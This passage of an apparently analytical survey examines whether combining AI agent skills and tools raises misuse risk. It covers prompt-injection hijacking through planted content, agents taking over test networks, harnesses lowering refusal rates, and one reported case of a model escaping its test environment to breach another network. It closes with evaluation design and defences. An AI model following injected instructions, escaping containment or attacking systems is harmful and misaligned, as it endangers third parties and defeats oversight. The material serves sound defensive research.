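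Combinations therefore made up about 5% of the vulnerabilities, compared with 83% in the fuzzing study. The two findings are also a tiny share of the roughly 1.26 million pairs that the 1,587 skills can form. Neither involved a skill from the single-skill findings, so checking skills one at a time would probably have missed both.

The scanner may have missed other combinations. It recognised 665 of 668 risky sets adapted from SCR-Bench, but researchers had deliberately built the links between the skills in those sets. Links between skills written by unrelated developers may be harder to spot.

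Wang and colleagues, by contrast, estimated that about 4% of pairs in the ClawHub registry carried a real risk. The two teams studied different collections, but most of the gap probably comes from what they counted. Wang and colleagues counted pairs whose combined abilities made a harmful workflow plausible, whereas Gandhi and colleagues required evidence that one skill's output would reach the other and lead to something the user had not authorised.

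Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) provide a third count in *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis*. They examined 13,598 skills that had passed ClawHub's security review and found 612 risky chains. When they planted hostile content in a closed network, agents followed the chains in 79.2% of tests on average, across three agent programs and three models. A chain counted if either of two attempts succeeded, so the rate is somewhat higher than it would be for a single attempt.

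The same study's results depend heavily on what counts as "safe". A different scanner, made by Cisco, had labelled at least one skill unsafe in 522 of the 612 chains. It had labelled every skill safe in only 84 chains (13.7%), and its labels were incomplete for the other six. A second check of the individual skills would therefore have given some warning for most of the chains, though not about the particular combination.

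Li and colleagues also measured how many connections between skills an agent could use, out of those that data types allow. Among 1,062 popular skills, they matched every output with every input that accepted the same type of data. Only 1.48% of these matches met their further conditions, chiefly that the agent could see the output and control the input. Pairing is therefore limited, as it is in Metasploit, even though agents can pass text between almost any two tools. Matching data types are an even weaker guide to which skills an agent can combine than matching platforms are to which exploits and payloads work together.

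Wang and colleagues ran a small set of trials in which agents using three Claude models had pairs of capabilities that could be dangerous together. The agents attempted a forbidden action in 17 of the 54 trials where the request came from the user, directly or indirectly, but in none of the 27 where it came from injected instructions. This does not contradict the results of Li and colleagues, who tested different models and attacks, but together the two studies show how much the rate of hijacking depends on the attack that researchers choose.

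No independent team appears to have repeated SCR-Bench's trials. Two studies reused its cases without running the agents again, so they cannot confirm the original rates. Gandhi and colleagues used the cases and their recorded outcomes to test their scanner. *LatentTriad* (2026) used 667 cases to test another detector and left out two of the 118 authorisation-confusion cases because each lacked a required version. Xie and colleagues themselves call for tests in larger registries and in conditions closer to real use, because their sandbox leaves out the variety of public skills and the restrictions that companies place on agents.

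### Requests from people who intend harm

Most of these experiments do not measure deliberate misuse.

| Experiment | Kind of harm |
|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, capability flow | Mostly error, because the neutral request describes an ordinary task |
| Xie and colleagues, trust transfer | An outsider's harmful package, which the agent installs by misjudgment |
| Xie and colleagues, authorisation confusion | Error of judgment |
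| Wu and colleagues, 225 vulnerabilities | Deliberate misuse by a user of the application |
| Wu and colleagues, 140 vulnerabilities | Hijacking through planted content |
| Gandhi and colleagues | Hijacking made possible by careless design |
| Li and colleagues | Hijacking through planted content |

The 225 vulnerabilities could let a malicious user make an application do something its operator would not want. In many cases, that user would be attacking somebody else's system through that system's agent. But the researchers counted flaws and did not measure what an attacker gained from using several tools.

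An older experiment, *SafeToolBench* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025), compared 1,200 risky requests, half of which needed one application and half of which needed several. One request of the second kind was to download a medical report and send it to a group of colleagues. The researchers asked models whether each request was risky. GPT-4o, the strongest model they tested, flagged 70.3% of the single-application requests and 71.5% of the others. Every other model in the results flagged a smaller share of the requests that needed several applications than of those that needed one, by roughly 2 to 15 percentage points.

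GPT-4o's equal scores are less reassuring than they seem, because GPT-4o also wrote the requests and rated their danger, and the researchers discarded those it rated below 7 out of 10. The test therefore left out many requests whose risk GPT-4o might have missed. The two halves of the test also contained different requests, so differences in subject matter may explain some of the other models' score gaps. All these models are now old, and a model that recognises a risky request may still carry it out.

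Wang and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison, which produced the clearest null result. They gave six models the same harmful request, to download and run a program, and changed only the skills described to the models. Each model answered three times under each condition.

| Skills described to the model | Agreed to the harmful request |
|---|---|
| None | 17 of 18 |
| First skill of the risky pair | 12 of 18 |
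| Second skill of the risky pair | 11 of 18 |
| Two unrelated skills | 12 of 18 |
| The risky pair | 11 of 18 |

The models agreed to help most often when they had no skills. The risky pair tied for the fewest agreements, and two unrelated skills produced about as many, so the results don't suggest that the risky pair made models more likely to help. The skill descriptions may have distracted the models or made the request look more suspicious, but with 18 answers per condition, the drop from the no-skill condition could also be partly luck.

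The models in this comparison had no working tools. Wang and colleagues recorded whether each model agreed to the request, so they measured willingness but could not measure what a willing model could have done with the skills. The null result also comes from a single harmful request, and they did not repeat the comparison with the Claude models they had tested with working tools.

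## Whether the tools or the model set the limit

A model that does not refuse a harmful request may still be unable to carry it out. Security researchers measure this ability by running agents on practice systems, often with the model's safeguards switched off. They can test whether the model or the tools limit an agent by changing one and keeping the other the same.

### Successive models on the same network

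The clearest comparison of models comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. It built Zero Energy, a mock network for a company doing sensitive research, with many standard defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol, also from OpenAI, never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the numbers as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, which lost a twelfth run to an unrelated fault.

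All three models probably had the same tools. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a single starting point for the models, a machine running Kali Linux, which comes with a large collection of security tools, including Metasploit. The models had no passwords for the company's systems, and AISI's only guidance was to gain administrator control of the research division's Windows machines. They had no internet access, so they could not download more tools. The Astra models built or repaired tools when they needed to, which AISI had not seen in its earlier tests. In Spera's terms, the models started with the same capabilities, but the Astra models could apply rules that GPT-5.6 Sol could not.

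The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) confirms that the safeguards were off for all three models. Security software ran automatically, but nobody watched for intruders or responded to them. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in. The result is therefore better evidence about moving through a network than about getting into one, and it doesn't show whether the models could avoid detection. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantages, they can't explain why it failed. AISI accepts that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

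GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The better model made the same attack about 60% cheaper, apparently without any new tools. This shows that the model set the limit when the toolkit was already large, although all 23 successes were against one network. AISI did not run the Astra models without the security tools, so we can't tell how much of the toolkit they needed.

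On smaller tasks the gap between the models is much narrower. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, gives average success rates of 100% for GPT-6 Astra and 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated network attacks, and 100% and 85% in finding and exploiting flaws. Small differences like these can become large over a long attack. If an agent has a 94% chance of completing each step of a 30-step attack, its chance of completing all of them is 0.94^30, or about 16%. Real agents can retry a failed step, and Zero Energy also required original research, so this is only part of the explanation. Still, a large set of tools does little for a model that can't complete a long sequence of steps.

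Comparisons of successive models are harder to interpret when the harness, the program that supplies a model's tools, instructions and memory, changes too. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* gives the success rate of whichever harness did best on its hardest tests, so a difference between two models' results could partly be due to their harnesses. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), another set of hacking tests, starts every agent with the same tools, again including Metasploit, but lets agents install more as they work. A stronger model might do better partly because it chooses better tools to install.

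### The same model with different tools

The general tool in these experiments is usually a command line, where an agent can write and run code. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a survey of AI systems for penetration testing, found that developers widely give agents a command line or a way to run Python code, and described this as a considerable advantage.

Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, measured what specialised tools add. They gave GPT-5.2 a command line, then added three components one after another. The first was a set of 38 security tools with structured inputs, documentation and stored patterns of expert attacks. The others were a planning method that estimates how hard each line of attack is and abandons hopeless ones, and a memory for what the agent has found. They ran three trials on 104 web security tasks,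 13 practice machines and a simulated company network of five machines.

| Components, all with GPT-5.2 | Web tasks completed | Practice machines taken over (of 13) | Network machines taken over (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command line only | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| With the tool layer | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| With planning as well | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| With memory as well | 85% | 12 | 4 |

The tool layer added 14 percentage points on the web tasks, where repeated trials varied by only two or three points. The extra practice machine could be luck, since those results varied by about one machine. On the company network, the tools added nothing, while planning and memory doubled the number of machines taken over. But Deng and colleagues always added planning and memory after the tools, so the experiment doesn't show what planning or memory would have done with only a command line.

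The layer also included instructions for using the tools, so even the 14 points did not come from the extra tools alone. In a separate test, the researchers gave an older system, PentestGPT, the documentation it had been missing, and its score on the web tasks rose from 27% to 38%.

The agents' failures help explain why the tool layer did so little on the network. Deng and colleagues examined 200 failed attempts by five older systems and traced 42% to gaps such as missing tools, wrong commands and misread output. The other 58% were failures of planning and memory. For example, an agent might find a password early on and lose track of it before it was needed. On the web tasks, which usually take one to three steps, better tools resolved 68% of failures. On the company network, where an attack takes five to ten steps, 79% of failures remained whatever tools the agent had. This counts against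 the prediction that more tools multiply misuse, because extra tools create most of their new combinations in long sequences, where these agents gained least from them.

A longer list of tools can even make it harder for a model to choose the right one. In *KaliBench* (2026), a test of whether models can use the tools in Kali Linux, narrowing the list of candidates raised the share of correct choices from 72.0% to 95.2% on average. Models still made many mistakes in writing the command, and hints about how to use the tool helped more with those.

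Ready-made exploits are the closest equivalent to Metasploit's modules. *Shell or Nothing* (2025) tested an agent with a collection of published exploits, each packaged with what it needs to run. When the packages left out the exploits' code libraries, 84% still built, but none of the exploits worked. An agent that uses such a collection benefits from someone else's careful packaging, as Metasploit's users do.

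### Changing the model and the system together

Deng and colleagues also ran five older hacking systems with four models each, which makes 20 combinations. The systems differ in planning and memory as well as in tools. Scores on the web tasks ranged from 27% to 49%, and a standard calculation shows how much of that variation goes with the model:

model's share = 5 × Σ(ȳₘ − ȳ)² ÷ Σ(yₘₛ − ȳ)²

Here yₘₛ is the score of model m in system s, ȳₘ is that model's average over the five systems, and ȳ is the average of all 20 scores. The upper sum runs over the models and the lower one over all the combinations. The result is 361.2 ÷ 637.2, or 57%. The same calculation for the systems gives 37%, so the model seems to matter more, but leaving out GPT-4o, which is much older than the other three models, reverses the result.

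| Share of the variation in web scores | All four models | Without GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 57% | 23% |
| System | 37% | 71% |
| Interaction and luck | 6% | 7% |

Both columns are correct for the models they cover. The model's share is large when the models differ greatly in ability and small when they are close, and the systems' share depends in the same way on how much the systems differ. A study's choice of what to compare can therefore make either factor look like the limit.

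Deng and colleagues conclude that the differences between systems shrink as models improve. The best system scored 44% higher than the worst with GPT-4o, but only 22.5% higher with GPT-5. In percentage points the gap shrank less, from 12 to 9. With GPT-5.2, their new system (shown in the earlier table) scored 85% and the best older system scored 61%, so the system around the model still mattered a great deal.

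Cochise, one of the older systems, was designed for Windows company networks. With each of the three newer models, it took over two of the network's five machines, while no other older system took over more than one. On the 13 practice machines, however, Cochise took over four with every model, old or new. The other systems took over four to six with GPT-4o and six to eight with the newer models. Cochise's specialised design raised the limit on the company network but seems to have stopped better models from improving its results on the practice machines.

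Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Harness is Not Secure*, come closer to deliberate misuse, because their test gives agents openly malicious requests. It includes 26 attacks that run from beginning to end on three imitation company computers, and a program checks whether the harm really happened. The researchers put four models into both a basic harness and OpenClaw, an open-source agent program. They counted an attack as begun if the agent called at least one tool instead of refusing. Converted from percentages to numbers of attacks, the results are:

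| Model | Basic harness: begun | Basic harness: succeeded | OpenClaw: begun | OpenClaw: succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 6 | 17 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 | 1 | 23 | 15 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 4 | 1 | 11 | 7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 6 | 1 | 22 | 6 |

OpenClaw increased the number of successful attacks for three models and reduced it for GPT-4o. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 1 success to 15, and much of that increase came from refusing less often. In the basic harness, it began four attacks and succeeded in one. At that rate, the 23 attacks it began in OpenClaw would have produced about six successes. The other nine suggest that it also worked better in OpenClaw, although a rate based on four attempts is very uncertain. A harness can therefore increase misuse without adding any ability, because the model may refuse less often inside it.

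Averages can hide effects like these. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) analysed 60,112 results from safety tests unrelated to hacking. The type of harness explained only 0.5% of the variation overall, yet changed one model's score on one test by 47.5 percentage points. SCR-Bench also found very large differences between models that had the same pair of skills.

Booz Allen, a consultancy with a commercial interest in the subject, argues that testing models by themselves understates the danger. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) tested 18 models on a realistic company network and scored them from the network's logs. Seventeen got in, but only Claude Mythos completed the whole attack. Constantin's *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (2026) reports that a cheap harness then closed the gap. This is good evidence that the model was not the only limit, but weaker evidence that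 tools were a limit, because a harness also provides memory and organises the work.

### What recorded attacks can show

Laboratory tests don't show how criminals and spies use the same technology. In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Booz Allen calls it the first large-scale espionage campaign that AI carried out almost entirely, and says that in such attacks people now step in only at critical decisions.

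In Booz Allen's other main example, the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, an AI model escaped from its test environment, found previously unknown flaws and broke into another organisation's network. Booz Allen describes the model as acting independently. The case shows what a model can do with the tools it finds or makes, but it is not an example of deliberate misuse.

Everyday crime seems to have changed less. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, writes that attackers use AI to improve phishing messages, copy websites and carry out parts of some attacks. He had seen no increase in attacks on flaws unknown to vendors, and he guesses that old flaws still work well enough for attackers. This is one practitioner's impression, but it fits the earlier evidence that mass attackers don't look for new methods while the old ones are profitable.

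None of these accounts shows that having more tools caused more harm. Suppose an AI company reports 100 successful attacks, 80 of them by attackers who had connected their agents to more than 20 tools. If 80% of all attackers, including those who failed, had that many tools, then attackers with large collections succeeded no more often than the rest. To check this, the company would also need data on attackers with fewer tools and on failed attempts.

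Threat reports can't supply this comparison because they cover only detected cases. An AI company can examine what happened on its own service, but it may never see an attacker who runs a freely downloadable model on a private computer. Luo and colleagues also point out that many steps in an AI-run attack use ordinary system utilities, which intrusion detection often misses. Attackers with specialised tools could then be overrepresented in the reports because they are easier to notice. A report can still establish that a particular kind of attack is possible outside a laboratory.

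### Crossing several models with several sets of tools

An experiment could separate the two explanations by running every model with every set of tools. The smallest version has a weaker and a stronger model, each with few tools and with many. Let W₁ and W₂ be the weaker model's success rates with few and many tools, and S₁ and S₂ the stronger model's. The interaction between model and tools is

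I = (S₂ − S₁) − (W₂ − W₁)

It measures how much more the stronger model gains from the extra tools than the weaker one does. The invented results below show three possibilities.

| What the tools do | W₁ | W₂ | S₁ | S₂ | I, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make up for a lack of ability | 20% | 50% | 80% | 85% | −25 |
| Help both models equally | 20% | 30% | 50% | 60% | 0 |
| Help the abler model more | 20% | 25% | 50% | 80% | +25 |

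The results should look like the top row if a capable model can write its own tools, and like the bottom row if tools and ability multiply each other. In the second case, each new generation of models would make the existing catalogue more dangerous. The top row could also appear because the tasks were too easy, since a model that already succeeds 80% of the time has little room to improve. Both Astra models already score 100% on Zero Energy, so it couldn't be used to compare their success rates with different tools, though differences in time and cost would still be informative.

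A full experiment would need more than two models and two tool sets. The tool sets could range from a bare command line, through a dozen common security programs, to a complete framework such as Metasploit, and another could add a login to a valuable account. The instructions, memory, starting access, budget and everything else would have to stay fixed. Researchers would turn off internet access so that agents couldn't download withheld tools. They would also need to count refusals separately, because otherwise a result like DeepSeek V4 Pro's would look like a pure gain in ability.

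Researchers already use this design in other fields. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), a study of agents answering general research questions, crosses five models with three harnesses. *MedicalHarness* (2026) does something similar for medical tasks and repeats each combination to separate a true interaction from luck. Repeats are essential when there are few tasks. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, one version of Claude Mythos Preview completed an earlier AISI test in three of ten attempts and a newer version in six. Two equally good versions would differ by at least that much by chance about a quarter of the time.

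Cost is the main obstacle. The GAIA study's design calls for 6,255 runs. These would cost about $1.05 million at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, but only about $1,100 at the typical 18 cents per web task for Deng and colleagues' system. Researchers with small budgets will be tempted to use short tasks, but Deng and colleagues found that extra tools helped most on those tasks, so a cheap version of the experiment would probably exaggerate the importance of tools.

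## Whether a common interface also helps defenders

A common interface can save work for defenders as well as attackers. If attackers build thousands of combinations from a few hundred standard parts, defenders can try to recognise, review or restrict the parts instead of each combination. For example, security software that recognised all 104 payloads in Metasploit 3.0 would cover all of its thousands of nominal exploit-payload pairs, whichever exploit delivered the payload. How much this helps depends on how easily attackers can change the parts and on who controls the interface.

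### Shared code and shared signatures

Security software often relies on signatures, which are descriptions of code or data found in known attacks. Metasploit's developers unintentionally made signatures easier to write by reusing code. Most of the framework's Windows payloads called Windows functions through the same short routine, which made up almost half of some of the smallest payloads. According to Rapid7's *Metasploit 6 Now Under Active Development* (2020), two signatures, one for 32-bit and one for 64-bit code, could match almost all of these payloads unless an encoder had disguised them. The signatures would also match any new payload that contained the routine.

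But because almost every Windows payload shared the routine, the developers could weaken detection of them all with a single change. Metasploit's release notes for version 6 call the old routine "an easy target for signature-based detection" and say the framework now varies it each time. Another feature of the routine stayed the same for more than five years, until Rapid7 varied that too in 2026. Defenders can still look for suspicious behaviour, but this is harder than matching a fixed piece of code.

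Version 6 also encrypted the traffic between Meterpreter and the framework. Rapid7 said it did this to hide the traffic from detection and to protect any passwords a tester collects from a client's machine. The change therefore helps criminals as well as the clients of honest testers.

Shared code remains useful to defenders when attackers copy it unchanged. Litvak (2020), in *VB2020*, proposed signatures based on the public code he had mapped to hacking groups.

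Defenders can also restrict access to a standard tool. Since 2023, Cobalt Strike's owner, Fortra, has worked with Microsoft and the health-sector security group Health-ISAC against unlicensed copies of the tool (The Record, *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*). Fortra's *Update Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* reports that the number of these copies in the wild fell by 80% in two years, though attacks may have fallen by less. Recorded Future (2025) found that Cobalt Strike still accounted for two-thirds of control servers for security-testing tools in 2024. Its share fell in 2025 while the shares of several rival tools grew, so some criminals may have switched. The campaign also relied partly on legal action, which would be harder to take over Metasploit because anyone may download it for free.

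### Metasploit as a tool for AI agents

The MCP server that came with Metasploit 6.5 in July 2026 lets an agent call the framework as a tool. Rapid7's first version, earlier that year, had eight tools and could only retrieve information. The current version has 16, of which 12 are read-only and on by default. An agent can use these to search for modules, look up the machines and flaws that a tester has found, and read the output of open sessions. The other four, which are off by default, run modules, check whether a target is vulnerable, send commands to a session and close sessions. If an agent calls one of these four while they are off, the server returns an error without passing the request on, according to Metasploit's documentation.

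This default protects owners from their own agents. If a tester asks an agent which of a client's machines look vulnerable, and the agent takes the question as an instruction to attack them, it still cannot run an exploit through the server.

The default also limits the damage from hijacking, a risk that Metasploit hardly had before. An agent that reads a session's output might follow instructions planted there. While the four tools are off, a hijacked agent cannot use this server to attack anything, even if the model does not detect that an outsider is directing it.

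Read-only tools can still contribute to harm, because some return passwords and other data that a tester has collected from targets. If the same agent has another tool that can log in to machines or send email, it could use that data to do damage. The server's default setting would not prevent this, because it restricts only what the agent does through that server.

None of this stops a server owner who intends harm. The owner can turn on all four tools with one setting, and can already use the whole framework without an agent. Rapid7 describes a "human-in-the-loop" gate for offensive actions, but the documentation describes only that setting, with no separate approval for each attack. Even if the AI application asked for approval each time, a malicious owner would give it. The server can keep a log, which might help an investigator after an accident, but logging is off by default and the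 owner controls it.

The setting could restrain a dishonest employee only if the employer ran the server, stopped the employee from changing its settings and blocked other ways of using Metasploit.

### Reviewing skills one at a time

Defenders can also intervene at public registries. Because skills follow a common file format, one program can scan hundreds of thousands of them. For *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) collected 238,180 different skills from three registries and GitHub. All three registries already scan skills automatically and show users the results.

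A widely cited figure is that 26.1% of skills contain at least one vulnerability. It comes from Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, who analysed 31,132 skills in December 2025, about two months after skills first appeared. Their system searched each skill for suspicious code and instructions, then asked an AI model to judge the candidates. It flagged 8,126 skills:

| Most serious pattern in the skill | Share of all skills | Example |
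|---|---|---|
| High severity | 5.2% | Hidden instructions to the agent |
| Medium severity | 8.1% | Sending data to an outside address |
| Low severity | 12.8% | Using outside software without fixing its version |

Nearly half of the flagged skills therefore had only low-severity problems, which usually come from carelessness. In a test on 200 skills that the researchers had labelled by hand, 86.7% of the system's flags were correct, and it found 82.5% of the vulnerable skills. The researchers also reviewed the 87 riskiest skills and found clear signs of malicious intent in 23. Liu and colleagues say readers should treat the 26.1% as "patterns warranting review", not as a count of malicious skills.

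Other scanners give very different rates. In data collected by Holzbauer and colleagues, the share of skills flagged ranged from 3.8% to 41.9%, depending on the scanner and the registry. Of the 27,111 skills that five scanners had all examined, 8,402 were flagged by at least one scanner, but only 33 were flagged by all five. A user who relied on a single scanner would get a verdict that the others often contradicted.

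Holzbauer and colleagues then examined the software project around each skill in 2,887 cases that two scanners had flagged. Only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. This suggests that scanners raise many false alarms about malice, but 0.52% probably underestimates the share of flagged skills that are dangerous. A case counted only if the project as a whole looked suspicious, which would exclude harmful skills in respectable projects and honest developers' mistakes.

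A review can also go out of date, because some registries only link to skills stored elsewhere. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills whose links led to seven abandoned projects. An attacker could have taken over those projects and replaced the skills after they had passed review. A registry that stores its own copies, as ClawHub does, reduces this risk.

Spera's theorem implies that even a perfect review of each skill would miss joint dependencies, because these depend on what else the user has installed, which the skill does not list. Xie and colleagues add that a reviewer cannot tell from one skill whether an agent will later treat that skill's output as a target or as permission to act. Liu and colleagues explicitly excluded chains of skills from their study.

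A registry could try to check combinations, but 238,180 skills form about 28 billion pairs, most of which nobody will ever install together. Checking is much easier on the user's own computer. Twenty installed skills form 190 pairs, and a twenty-first adds only 20 more.

False alarms are then the main drawback. *Scientific Agent Skills* (Kassis, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a library of 163 skills for scientific work and a scanner that checks them both individually and in groups. The scanner produced 988 findings, of which 449 concerned two or more skills together. Many of these 449 are probably coincidental. The rule that produced the most findings flags skills whose descriptions seem to complement each other, and one finding lists nearly every skill that reads data as part of a possible chain. Kassis and colleagues, who maintain the library, had not yet checked the 449 findings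 by hand, which would take about 75 hours at ten minutes each.

### Combining the rules of every tool in a session

In July 2026, Schneider and colleagues proposed a policy check that covers all the tools in a session together. Each tool has a policy that sets, among other things, how sensitive the data it handles can be and whether it can send data outside the organisation. Before the session starts, the system combines the policies by taking the strictest value of each rule.

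The system has two modes. In the strict mode, every tool must have clearance for the most sensitive data that any tool in the session handles. The looser mode drops that requirement but still keeps internal data away from tools that can send it outside. In both modes, a second check during the session records the most sensitive data the agent has actually read, and ends the session if the agent then tries to send something out against the rules.

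The researchers ran the first check on every pair and triple of their 16 policies and 32 tools:

| Combinations | Number | Blocked, strict mode | Blocked, looser mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of policies | 120 | 79.2% | 42.5% |
| Triples of policies | 560 | 95.5% | 60.5% |
| Ordered pairs of tools | 992 | 71.0% | 32.5% |
| Triples of tools | 4,960 | 90.7% | 47.4% |

The rates for tools are lower because several tools can share a policy, and tools with the same policy can always work together.

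These figures follow from how the researchers labelled the tools and don't measure the share of attacks prevented. Of the 16 policies, two were at the highest level of sensitivity, six at the next, five at the third and three at the lowest. Policies at the same level form 1 + 15 + 10 + 3 = 29 of the 120 possible pairs. The strict mode requires equal clearance, so it automatically blocks the other 91. Special restrictions on email block four more, for a total of 95, or 79.2%. If 13 of the policies had been at one level and one at each of the other three, the requirement for equal clearance would have blocked only 42 pairs (35%), even though the tools would have been just as dangerous.

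It is easier to see how blocking hinders legitimate work in the looser mode. Of the 51 pairs it blocks, 48 combine a policy for sending data outside with one for internal or more sensitive data. These include the pair that could leak a salary file, but also the pair needed to email a project folder to a client. An agent also could not read the company's files and search the web in the same session, because a web search sends a request outside.

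In the researchers' own example of a harmless session, an agent reads public documents, looks up products in a database, analyses the results and posts a summary to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The session would pass the second check because everything the agent reads is public. But under the published policies, the first check would stop the session from starting in either mode, because the tools for reading files and querying databases can also handle confidential data.

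Schneider and colleagues reply that wrongly blocking a task is less harmful than wrongly allowing one, because an organisation can notice a bad block and correct the policy but cannot take back a leaked document. This argument is strong for payroll records and weaker for routine work, where frequent blocks would put pressure on staff to relax the rules. The researchers expect some of that pressure, since developers want their tools to run smoothly and tend to prefer permissive policies. They would therefore have a central security team set minimum levels, and they also suggest splitting work into shorter sessions with fewer tools.

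### Which harms the interface can prevent

The common interface is most useful against accidents and hijacking, because in those cases the agent's owner wants the protection to work. An owner has no reason to switch off a safe default or ignore a warning about a bad skill, unless false alarms and blocked tasks become too much trouble. Rules about tool combinations suit these cases especially well, because they limit what a confused or hijacked agent can do even when the problem goes undetected.

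Restrictions on an agent can also limit deliberate misuse when the person directing it does not control the system it runs on. A rule that prevents an agent from sending out confidential files applies to dishonest employees as well as honest ones. But the employer has to enforce the rule on every route out of the company, or a dishonest employee can attach the file to an ordinary email.

Attackers who run their own agents can remove any restriction on their side and install whatever skills they like, so the remaining defences are on machines that somebody else controls. Signatures can work there, although they become less useful if a capable model writes new code for each attack. Services can also set limits. A bank, for example, can refuse large transfers through its MCP server whichever agent requests them. Such limits should last better than signatures as models improve, because an attacker's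 model can rewrite attack code but cannot change the bank's rules without first breaking into the bank.

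## What an evaluation should test

Most disputes about combined tools concern what an agent can do only when it has certain tools. Researchers can measure this by giving the same model the same tasks and changing only the tools. They need several comparisons, because a high rate of harm with two tools doesn't show that the combination caused it.

### Comparison groups

An evaluation could use a simulated warehouse with 100 numbered boxes, one of which has a star on it. The rules forbid painting the starred box, so painting it stands in for a harmful act. Tool A reports the number of the starred box. Tool B paints any box whose number it receives. A user asks the agent to paint the starred box.

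| Tools the agent has | Question the result answers |
|---|---|
| None | Does the outcome occur, or seem to occur, without the tools? |
| A only | Is A enough by itself? |
| B only | Is B enough by itself? |
| A and B | Do the two together produce more harm than their separate rates predict? |
| A general code-running tool | Does a capable model need ready-made tools at all? |

An agent that can run code might write a short program that finds the star in the warehouse's records and changes the colour of that box. If it succeeds as often this way as it does with A and B, and with as few resources, the ready-made tools add little, as developers who prefer a single general tool would expect. If it succeeds only with A and B, the agent needs the catalogue's tools for this task.

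The code-running tool needs the same access to the warehouse's records as A and B have. Otherwise an agent might fail because it lacks a login, even if the model can write the tools it needs. Researchers could run this group with and without that access. If an agent succeeds only with access, missing permissions explain its failures in the other runs.

Many agents can already run code, so another group should have A, B and the code-running tool. Comparing this group with one that has only the code-running tool shows what the catalogue adds to such an agent. The capability-flow test in SCR-Bench has the first four groups in the table but none with a code-running tool, so it can't show whether a model could have replaced the skills with its own code.

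### The interaction effect

Let p(A) be the rate of harm with tool A alone, p(B) the rate with tool B alone and p(AB) the rate with both. The interaction effect is

I = p(AB) − [1 − (1 − p(A))(1 − p(B))]

If the two tools cause harm independently, the chance that neither does is (1 − p(A))(1 − p(B)). The expression in square brackets is therefore the expected rate of harm from two tools that don't interact. If A alone leads to harm in 10% of attempts and B alone in 20%, the expected rate is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28%. An observed rate of 50% would give an interaction effect of 22 percentage points.

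In the capability-flow test, Xie and colleagues found average rates of 0% with the discovery skill alone, 1.4% with the execution skill alone and 33.6% with both under the neutral request:

I = 0.336 − [1 − (1 − 0)(1 − 0.014)] = 0.336 − 0.014 = 0.322

The average effect is 32.2 points, but it varies enormously between models.

| | A alone | B alone | Expected with both | Observed with both | Interaction effect |
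|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine models | 0.0% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 33.6% | 32.2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | −1.2 points |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 91.5% | 90.0 points |

Both models had the same pairs of skills, so the effect depends on the combination of model and tools. A registry could not usefully give a pair of skills a single danger score, and a laboratory could not give a single score for how its model handles combinations in general.

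The small negative effect for Claude Opus 4.5 is weak evidence that the second skill made the model safer. Its 1.2% rate represents nine harmful outcomes in 750 attempts. Each case had five attempts, so as few as two cases could have produced all nine. The large effects also call for some caution because the scoring rule required both skills, which kept the single-skill rates close to zero.

Assuming independence doesn't affect these three results, because when p(A) is zero, the expected rate is p(B) however the failures are related. The assumption matters when both tools can cause harm alone. If each does so in 20% of attempts, the formula gives an expected rate of 36%. But the expected rate is actually 20% if both tools cause harm on the same fifth of the tasks, and 40% if they never cause harm on the same task. An observed rate of 36% could therefore mean an effect of 16, 0 or −4 percentage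 points. Researchers can reduce this problem by attempting each task several times under each condition, calculating the effect for each task and averaging the results.

The formula is also wrong if harm sometimes occurs without either tool. Suppose that happens in 10% of attempts and the tools add nothing, so every group scores 10%. The formula then gives an expected rate of 19% and an interaction effect of −9 percentage points. The correction is to divide the product (1 − p(A))(1 − p(B)) by 1 − p(0), where p(0) is the rate with no tools. The expected rate becomes 1 − (0.9 × 0.9) ÷ 0.9 = 10%, and the interaction effect is zero.

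### Sampling a large catalogue

Thirty tools form 435 pairs and 4,060 sets of three, ignoring order. Five attempts at a single task with each combination would take 2,175 runs for the pairs and 20,300 for the sets of three, and a useful test needs many tasks. The single-tool groups would take only 150 runs per task, because each tool's result can be reused for every pair that includes it.

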